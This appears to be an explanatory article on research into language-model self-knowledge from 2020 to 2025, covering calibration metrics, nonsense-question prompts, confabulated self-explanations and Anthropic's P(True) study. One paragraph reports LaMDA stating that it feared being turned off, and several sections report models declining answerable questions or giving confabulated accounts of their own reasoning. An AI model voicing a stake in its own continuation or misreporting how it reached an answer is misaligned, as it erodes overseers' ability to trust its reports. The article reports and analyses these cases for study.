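# How Expert Opinion on Language Model Self-Knowledge Changed Between 2020 and 2025

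## What it means for a language model to know what it knows

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Researchers who study self-knowledge in these models ask whether a model's output contains accurate information about how likely its answers are to be right, which questions it can handle, what led it to an answer, and what is happening inside it as it computes. Between 2020 and 2025, machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists and philosophers argued over these questions, often using the same words for different things.

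The word "know" is loaded because experts disagree fiercely over whether machine-learning models "understand" anything, as noted in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Most of the experiments avoid this dispute by testing whether a measurable output, either a probability or a sentence, tracks some fact about the model, which can be determined whether or not the model understands anything.

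### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Breeden (2026), in *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "unhappiness", which might be split into "un", "happi" and "ness". The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens in Breeden's account, and each has its own list of numbers, typically 1,000 to 10,000 long. The model passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at each position as a weighted average over the text so far, with weights that depend on the text, and then transforms the result. After the last layer, the numbers for "bank" are different in a sentence about deposits than in one about a river.

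The list at the last position settles what comes next. The model compares it with a learned list for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token $k$ a score $z_k$, and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After "The cat sat on the", the tokens "mat" and "floor" get high probabilities and "democracy" gets a very low one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again.

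Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training. Anthropic describes a model's internal state before it responds as a long list of numbers, which is all anyone sees when first looking inside the model. Researchers usually use "internal states" to mean patterns in the activations. To count as introspective, a report has to depend on the particular state it describes, since every word a model outputs depends on its activations in some way.

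Developers set a model's parameters by repeatedly guessing, checking and updating. Given "Mary had a little", the model assigns probabilities to the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that "lamb" is more probable next time. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which only continues text. In CSET's example, such a model produces working code when the text opens with "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", but may well not when politely asked for the same function.

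Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the usual method, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), developers first train the model further on example instructions and good responses. They then tune it towards answers that people prefer, often using a second model that has learned to approximate those preferences.

This difference matters for self-knowledge because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, while a reward for preferred answers does not. The standard pretraining penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, a textbook result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If a word follows some phrase 30% of the time, the model does best by giving that word a probability of 30%. In practice, the same researchers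 found that large image classifiers were still overconfident.

### Four abilities under one name

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Self-prediction is forecasting one's own behaviour, including whether one will answer a question correctly. A quiz contestant who buzzes before fully recalling the answer is predicting that she will recall it in time.

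Self-explanation is saying why one gave an answer, and it is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. A driver who says she braked for a cyclist has explained herself faithfully if the cyclist made her brake. Introspection is reporting an internal state through a process that depends on that state, though stricter definitions add conditions. A man is introspecting when he notices a tune running through his head, but not when he infers that he must have one there because he has just spent an hour in a supermarket that plays music.

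These are four different abilities rather than degrees of one. The forecaster could be well calibrated about rain while knowing nothing about herself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model judging whether an answer is correct is judging a fact about the world, even if the answer was its own. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that calibration studies often conflate real metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) with the evaluation of content.

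Predicting whether one will get a question right looks more like self-knowledge, though Kadavath and colleagues also caution in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general. An experienced quizmaster can tell that most contestants will miss an obscure question without knowing what any particular contestant knows.

Claude's handling of unfamiliar names shows how self-prediction can work without much introspection. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model declines questions about people it has no information on. A circuit, which is a group of components that act together, is on by default and produces a statement that the model lacks the information. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that switch the circuit off, while an unknown name, "Michael Batkin",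 leaves it on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error happens without intervention when the model recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person.

The model's "I don't know" is often accurate, but it depends on whether the name is familiar, not on a check for the fact itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this sort of mechanism as a separate self-modelling circuit that answers questions about the model's knowledge without introspecting on its activations. Familiarity is also an internal state, and the refusal does depend on it, but it isn't the state that the words "I don't know" describe.

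A model's ability to explain itself can also fail independently of its other kinds of self-knowledge. Asked for 36+59, Claude gives 95. Anthropic's researchers found that it uses parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that computes the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A model like this could be perfectly calibrated on addition and predict its own score exactly, yet still describe its method incorrectly. Accurate introspection doesn't guarantee the other kinds of self-knowledge either. A student, for example, can accurately report her nerves before an exam and badly misjudge her mark.

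### Calibration in numbers

There are two common ways to measure a model's confidence, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls explicit and implicit. The explicit way is to ask the model how confident it is, which gives an answer such as "I'm 70% sure." The implicit way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. The two measures can disagree, and according to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

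Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 80% confidence, and 60 are right. Good calibration would require 80 right answers, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Real models spread their confidence over many values, and researchers need one number for the lot. The usual choice is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

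$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the model's average confidence in them. In the example, all the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20. If instead the model gave half its answers at 90% confidence and got 80% of those right, and gave the other half at 60% confidence and got 60% right, the ECE would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, so ECE figures from different papers aren't always directly comparable.

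If the first model lowers its confidence to 60% on every question and still gets 60 of 100 right, its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the 40 wrong answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and gives every answer 60% confidence, all 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so it scores 1,200 out of 2,400, or 0.5, the same as guessing.

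A respondent can also separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical respondent that gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every incorrect one. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a less extreme example with two models. The first reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, while the second reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong, and is right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) favours the first model, though anyone who had to act on the answers would want the second.

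| Confidence over 100 answers | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 60 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every answer | 90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 60 | 0.396 | 1 |
| 95% when right, 60% when wrong | 80 | 0.16 | 1 |

Bad calibration is easier to repair than a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Once someone notices that a respondent's "99%" always means "wrong", they can relabel it, but relabelling can't extract any information from a respondent who says 60% for every answer.

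Real models fall in between. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, which means its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they also found that its confidence was too high overall. An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. One model in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 exam-style questions, has an overall AUROC of 0.712 but scores 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

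Servajean and Servajean argue that a gap in AUROC between two models may only reflect a gap in skill at the task, because the more skilled model has more information on which to base its confidence. They prefer meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how good at the task an ideal observer would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings, and they divide it by the model's actual skill. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence ratings used all the information available to it. GPT-5 and two other models all scored below 1 on three simple two-choice tasks, in some cases only slightly. The method requires two-choice questions, but most questions people ask chatbots don't have that form.

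Mistakes in marking answers can also distort these measurements. Cacioli ranked several small models by how informative their confidence was, then found that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. This was mostly because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. With corrected marks, the top-ranked model dropped to third of four.

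### Confabulation and privileged access

Confabulation is a plausible account of one's own reasons or states that is not based on them. For example, a shopper might take the jar at the end of the shelf because it is nearest but, when a friend asks why, praise the label. She isn't lying, but she has no better access to the cause than her friend does, and she gives the sort of reason people generally have for choosing jars. Van Duijn and colleagues cite classic 1977 experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably were not the causes.

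Claude's story about carrying the 1 fits the definition well. Anthropic's guess is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do sums separately. Note that a confabulated account can be true by luck. Had the model really carried the 1, the same sentence, from the same source, would have been correct, so accuracy alone doesn't rule confabulation out. (Anthropic also uses "confabulate" for invented facts about the world, such as Batkin's chess. The narrower sense is the one that matters for self-knowledge.)

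Privileged access is information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer of its inputs and outputs cannot. If you pick a number between 1 and 100, you know what it is, while a close friend might only guess it from your habits. But the friend may well predict better than you whether you will be late for dinner. A model that predicts its own behaviour well has therefore shown privileged access only if an outsider with the same evidence does worse. The outsider in this definition sees only text. A researcher who reads the model's activations may find information that the model never reports.

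### Whose opinion, and how anyone would know it

The experts in this dispute come from three fields with different standards of proof. Machine-learning researchers, many of them at the companies that build the models, ran most of the experiments, and they tend to want a score that training can improve. Cognitive scientists such as Steyvers and Peters distinguish calibration from sensitivity and ask whether a model forms a second judgement about its first one, as people are thought to do. Philosophers ask what would make a model's access to its own states privileged.

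Nobody asked the same panel the same questions about these four abilities in both 2020 and 2025. Any claim about consensus is therefore an inference from published statements, company practices, and surveys that mostly covered related topics.

Even recent publications disagree about much the same evidence. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) holds that models have "genuine, measurable access" to information about their own states and that their self-reports are not mere confabulation. Van Duijn and colleagues, who discuss several of the same experiments, call the results on privileged access mixed and say the capacity, if it exists, is narrow and unreliable. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) cites one paper subtitled "Language models can learn about themselves by introspection" and another titled "Large language models cannot explain themselves".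 Both titles could be right because they concern different abilities, so counting them as evidence for and against "self-knowledge" may suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

Company practice is harder to fake but less informative. Anthropic trains Claude to decline to answer when it doesn't know, and describes the results as relatively successful but imperfect. That training probably wouldn't work unless something inside the model separated familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. It is therefore decent evidence that the company's engineers rely on such a signal, but it provides no evidence about whether they think Claude can introspect.

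## Nonsense questions and the first calibration tests, 2020 to mid-2022

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave a limited group of testers access to GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. One tester, the software engineer Kevin Lacker, described his experiments in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). He began each session with OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five simple factual questions and their correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered who was president of the United States in 1801 and how many eyes a giraffe has. When Lacker asked, "How do you sporgle a morgle?", it answered, "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." It also said that the sun has one eye and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it said that it did.

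Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say "I don't know", but warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically. Every example in the default prompt paired a question with a direct answer. GPT-3 only continues text, so another direct answer was the obvious continuation, whatever the question.

### A prompt that allowed "yo be real"

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that GPT-3 was completing the conversation as the AI character in it would, and was "not trying to be right". The prompt therefore had to specify what that character could do. Cammarata added an introduction describing a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject absurd questions.

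Cammarata hadn't tried many prompts and admitted that this one might have been lucky. Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) tested it at greater length. OpenAI's interface displayed the probability of each candidate for the next token, so Sabeti could see how close the alternatives were. After "How many bonks are in a quoit?", the token "yo" had a probability of 36%, and the next most likely, "A", had 17.5%. When Sabeti typed in the "A", GPT-3 continued with the claim that a quoit has two bonks.

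Sabeti then wrote a prompt with thirteen examples, five of them nonsense, and set the software to always pick the most probable token. GPT-3 treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible and 14 of 15 nonsense questions as nonsense. The nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square. Five of the seven errors on sensible questions were about things nobody could know, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

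These counts slightly overstate how well the prompt worked. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every example starting with "How" was nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions to the examples and counted the corrected result. The totals also leave out several sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. One example asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 then rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" GPT-3 was clearly matching words some of the time, but that doesn't easily explain why it rejected a question about how many kidneys a pencil has and answered "Two" for a cow.

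### Why the sceptics were unmoved

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had an answer to this kind of defence in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which *MIT Technology Review* published in August 2020. OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran their tests. In one test, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

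Marcus and Davis found that they could get the right answer by presenting the story as a multiple-choice question about whether the mixture was safe. But they objected that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. They believed that GPT-3 learns how words go together but nothing about the world, so an occasional success shows little.

That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice. It is a weaker reason to think that the model lacked the relevant information, since people also have to understand a task before they can show what they know. But one correct choice between two options hardly proves that the information was there. Douglas Summers-Stay, the colleague who ran the tests, compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character. Like Cammarata, he thought GPT-3 was playing a part. The disagreement was over whether it had any knowledge that a different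 part could bring out.

Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an article for *The Economist* of June 2022, made the charge specifically about self-knowledge. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel (18 hours and 33 minutes, it answered) and when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt (October 2016). Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. Consciousness, in Hofstadter's view, would require a system to know its own strengths and weaknesses, and that was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to the estimate. (By 2023 Hofstadter's view of this kind of AI had changed, as *Douglas Hofstadter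 changes his mind on deep learning and AI* relates.)

A user called rictic replied on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and reasoning. Rictic told GPT-3 to answer questions about real events and to respond "yo be real" to nonsense, then flipped a coin to decide which kind of question to ask each time. GPT-3 separated Hofstadter and Bender's questions from sensible ones on the first and only attempt. Rictic used text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, unlike the 2020 base model.

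One commenter pointed out that the prompt makes the task much easier. People rarely ask nonsense questions in ordinary text, so a model should start with a very low probability that any given question is nonsense. The commenter suggested 1 in 10,000, rising to about 1 in 3 once the prompt announces that nonsense is coming. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to get from either starting point to 80%:

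$$\frac{P(\text{nonsense}\mid \text{question})}{P(\text{sense}\mid \text{question})} = \frac{P(\text{nonsense})}{P(\text{sense})} \times \frac{P(\text{question}\mid \text{nonsense})}{P(\text{question}\mid \text{sense})}$$

The left side has to reach 0.8/0.2, or 4. With a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, the last factor must be about 40,000. With a starting probability of 1 in 3, it only has to be 8, and a crude cue, such as the rarity of "transported" near "Egypt" and "bridge", might be enough for that. GPT-3's success with the prompt therefore doesn't show that it understood what was wrong with the questions. Nor was it necessarily clueless when it failed without the prompt, because a model with a fair amount of relevant information could still fall short of 40,000.

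### Nonsense or merely unusual?

Ernest Davis suspected that the prompt separated ordinary questions from odd ones, whether or not the odd ones made sense. Davis (2022) tested this with about 25 questions, most of them meaningful but unlikely to appear in GPT-3's training text. Because "yo be real" is also a natural reply to a question that no one could be expected to answer, Davis added "I don't know" as an option. GPT-3 was supposed to answer the questions it could, say "I don't know" to other meaningful questions, and say "yo be real" only to nonsense. The prompt included one example of each response.

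GPT-3 labeled three meaningful questions as nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It answered "I don't know" to nine questions that Davis considered answerable, five of them quite easy. The nine included whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. It gave a real answer to seven questions and got five right. In one of its two errors, it answered "yes" when asked about a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 7 April 2024, right after correctly answering "yes" for 8 April.

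From a very small sample, Davis judged that GPT-3 probably told the categories apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". That seems right, and it fits Sabeti's rainbows. The errors were also mostly the opposite of the ones Hofstadter complained about. With this prompt, GPT-3 declined questions it could probably have answered. When Davis reran some of the questions with rictic's original wording, which had no "I don't know" option, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously declined. How often GPT-3 declined to answer therefore depended heavily on which replies the prompt offered, which makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability.

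### The first calibration tests

Lacker had noticed that OpenAI's interface provided data beyond the text of an answer and wondered whether that data could show when to trust the answer. Other researchers were already studying this in earlier models, using hundreds or thousands of questions instead of a few dozen.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-3. They trained each model to choose among a few labels or endings, such as which of four sentences best continues a passage, and compared the probabilities it gave its answers with how often they were right. On the sentence task, RoBERTa was right 82% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.018. On a harder set of passages, built to exploit the statistical patterns such models rely on, its accuracy fell to 42% and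 its ECE rose to 0.119.

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so RoBERTa's average confidence on the hard set was at most about 54%, down from roughly 82% on the ordinary set. That drop was too small to match the drop in accuracy. Desai and Durrett closed most of the remaining gap by training RoBERTa to aim for 90% on the correct answer instead of 100%, which cut ECE on the hard set to 0.021. But the same change raised ECE on the ordinary set fivefold, to 0.088, because it also lowered RoBERTa's confidence there, where it hadn't been too high.

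Desai and Durrett wrote that a calibrated model at least gives a signal that it "knows what it doesn't know". In their experiments, however, the signal concerned sentences, and the models had trained on thousands of similar ones. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) examined models that produce answers as text. The researchers took T5, BART and GPT-2, computed the probability of each candidate answer to a question, and rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1. When they asked whether the results were well calibrated, their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

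A version of T5 with extra training on question answering got 77% of ordinary multiple-choice questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095. On a much harder set of exam-style questions, it got 44% right, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, its rounded probabilities were 100% for "respiration" and 0% for "photosynthesis".

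Researchers could fix much of this without teaching the model new facts. One method, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant $T$ before the scores become probabilities. If two answers have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets 98% when $T$ is 1 and 88% when $T$ is 2. The top answer stays the same, but the model is less sure of it. Jiang and colleagues first trained the model to compare candidate answers directly, which reduced ECE on the exam questions from 0.222 to 0.144. Temperature scaling then reduced it to 0.075. Accuracy hardly changed. They also found that a larger version of the model was better calibrated, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues had seen in image classifiers.

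They also found that the probability a model gave an answer could depend more on its wording than its meaning. For a question about someone who had practised for months for a driving test, the model gave the correct answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04 and the near-synonym "dedicated" 0.94. A token probability measures how likely particular words are to come next, so it is a poor guide to whether a claim is true when the claim can be worded in many ways.

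### Confidence in words

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) avoided the wording problem by training GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer, as in "Confidence: 61%". They used 21 kinds of arithmetic task. The sums that were hard for GPT-3 differed from those that are hard for people, so it couldn't do well by copying how people express doubt.

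The researchers divided the tasks into sub-tasks by features such as the number of digits. They had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each and used its success rate as the confidence it should state for every question in that sub-task. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 such examples, all addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". The second test was a large shift from training, because GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions and 21% on the training tasks. They scored GPT-3 by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 50% in a right answer scores 0.25, or 25 on the percentage scale used here, where lower is better.

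| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated in words | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Trained probability of "True" after the answer | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Same confidence every time | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence clearly performed best on the questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving the same number every time, and worse than both kinds of token probability. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated under these shifts, which is fair for the two tests together.

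They also argued that GPT-3 was drawing on information it had before the training. When they skipped the training and put 50 examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the trained model, even though 50 examples cover very few of the possible questions. A simple statistical model that saw only the operation, the number of digits and the number format did worse than GPT-3 on both tests. The gap was tiny for questions with several right answers (29.0 for GPT-3 against 29.7, where lower is better) and larger for multiplication and division (12.7 against 17.7). The GPT-3 scores in this comparison differ from those in the main results.

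The way the training questions were labelled makes the result weak evidence that GPT-3 recognised doubt about its own particular answers. Every question in a sub-task had the same label, so 10 × 10 could get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3, as the researchers noted. The training therefore rewarded GPT-3 for identifying which kinds of sum it usually gets wrong. That is information about GPT-3 rather than about people, and it's more than Hofstadter allowed a month later, but an outsider could also learn it by watching GPT-3 do enough arithmetic.

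### LaMDA's statements about itself

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He published an edited conversation in which LaMDA produced statements that it was a person, was aware of its existence and was afraid of being turned off. There were no right answers to check these statements against, as there had been when Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3's stated confidence. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence didn't support them. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

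There was good reason to think that LaMDA would have claimed to be aware whether or not it was. It had learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe their feelings, and Google had then tuned it towards replies that raters found sensible, specific and interesting. When a question assumes that the model has an inner life, a vivid account of one does well on all three criteria. If LaMDA was about equally likely to claim awareness with or without having any, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and the claim should hardly change anyone's mind. By the same reasoning, a denial from LaMDA would have been no evidence against sentience.

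GPT-3's statement to Lacker that it understood his nonsense questions has the same defect. Such a statement counts as evidence only if someone can show that the model's output would have been different if the facts had been different.

### Absurd premises in 2026

Early users reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could handle Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt. Current tests use less obvious nonsense. According to Arena, a company that compares AI models, the second version of a test called BullshitBench has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written with 13 techniques for producing nonsense, and covers more than 80 models. Three AI judges grade each response as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance.

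The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Towards the end of that year, Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time, well ahead of the GPT and Gemini models. One of the benchmark's three judges is a Claude model, and the judges agree only about 80% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much.

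The old argument about whether GPT-3 could recognise nonsense has also come back. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark's method, objects that some charts report a "detection rate" while the grading depends on how the model behaves. In one case, a response failed because it built a scoring framework around an invented concept instead of refusing. A model might recognise that a concept is invented and go along with the user anyway, just as GPT-3 might have recognised nonsense while playing a character who answers everything.

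The phrasing of a question still greatly affects accuracy, at least for smaller models. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) asked models about false claims, using questions that presupposed the claim to varying degrees. With a medium amount of reasoning before each answer, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was 79% accurate when the question presupposed nothing and 30% accurate when it presupposed the claim most strongly. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy on the most strongly worded questions was 16%. Models of similar size can also differ widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, 43 to 62 percentage points more than three comparable small models. The same model wrongly refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions.

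Better calibration might not solve this. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) took 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of them with a false premise, and tested whether five models' confidence in their answers could be used to separate the two halves. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. Asking directly about the premise didn't help much either. On a scale where 1 means the question is sound, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the sound questions an average of 0.93 and the ones with false premises 0.84.

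## The July 2022 study "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know"

A month after Hofstadter called GPT-3 clueless about its own cluelessness, researchers at Anthropic published a much larger test of whether language models can judge their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 11 July 2022 and the last in November. Their long-term interest was honesty, and they argued that an AI system can't be honest about how confident it is unless it can recognise what it does and doesn't know.

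The study used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, so the largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3. In the first experiments the models only had to evaluate answers that somebody else had written, but by the last ones they had to predict, before producing any answer, whether they would get it right.

### Lettered answers

Jiang and colleagues had found that the probability a model assigned to an answer could depend heavily on the wording. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling the possible answers with letters and having the model reply with a letter. Each reply was then a single token, and probability was no longer split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The model's calibration was worse when it had to write out the whole answer.

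When the answer options were labeled with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They did well even on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Earlier researchers had usually needed to adjust a model's probabilities afterwards to get similar results. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy had no noticeable correlation with calibration, so high accuracy didn't explain the results.

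A model can choose from a list just by comparing the options, though. It can rate George Washington above Barack Obama and Michael Jackson as the first US president without judging whether Washington is correct. To test for more than comparison, the researchers replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". If the option they removed was the right one, then to answer correctly the model had to judge each of the others wrong.

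Replacing an answer option with "none of the above" sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU and made calibration on that option much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this.

Perhaps the models could compare answers but couldn't judge them singly. The next experiment counts against that. The researchers took the correct answer to each question and one wrong answer chosen at random, showed the model each of them alone, and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. So it could judge an answer in isolation if the prompt asked for that directly, and at least some of the trouble came from the phrase "none of the above". (The true-or-false test may also have been easier. A wrong answer picked at random is often sillier than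 the most tempting of three.)

### A quick fix for a post-trained model

Kadavath and colleagues ran one short experiment on a model that Anthropic had tuned with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. The model's calibration looked very poor. This didn't surprise them, since such training tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

To correct the model's calibration, the study used temperature scaling, as Jiang and colleagues had. With the constant $T$ set to 2.5, a 99% confidence in one of two options becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%. The same value largely corrected the calibration on three tests. If each test had needed its own temperature, the method would have been of little use for new kinds of questions.

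The result suggested that post-training had exaggerated the model's confidence, but that the confidence still carried information about which answers were correct. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix. This concern became much more important once most people were using chat models.

### P(True): asking a model about its own answer

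The true-or-false format works on any answer, including one the model has just written. In the basic version, the model answers a question in its own words, and the researchers then paste that answer into a new prompt, such as "Question: Which river flows through Vienna? Proposed Answer: the Danube. Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False. The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the continuation.

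They tried this on trivia questions from TriviaQA, on arithmetic, and on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply a missing word in a passage. They also used two tasks with long answers, GSM8K (school maths word problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

Without solved examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. (This "zero-shot" prompt still contained six handwritten examples, which the researchers hadn't tried to optimise.) In arithmetic, almost every answer got more than 50%, whether right or wrong. Yet the largest model's P(True) was still noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Twenty solved examples made the calibration reasonably good but added very little to the AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones. The examples apparently taught the model what scale to use for a distinction it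 could already make.

The researchers improved performance further by showing the model five of its own answers to each question, listed in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct. The improvement was significant on tasks with short answers and smaller on maths problems and programs.

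Part of the reason may be that a list of attempts shows some of the information that was previously only in the model's probabilities. If the attempts at 33 + 4 are 37, 37, 40, 36 and 37, even a reader who knew no arithmetic could see that 37 is the model's most common answer.

P(True) was still useful, because answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this gap widened as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models' ability to check answers improves faster with size than their ability to produce them. That comparison is more reliable than the raw scores, some of which make small models look better than they are. For example, a model that gets nearly every programming problem wrong can look well calibrated by answering "false" every time.

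It is less clear how much of this is *self*-knowledge. The researchers pointed out that a language model has no explicit way of telling which tokens in its prompt it wrote and which came from someone else. They also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and smaller models' answers were easier for every model to judge. Models had no obvious advantage in judging their own answers. If anything, their own answers were harder to judge, presumably because each model had already picked answers it rated plausible.

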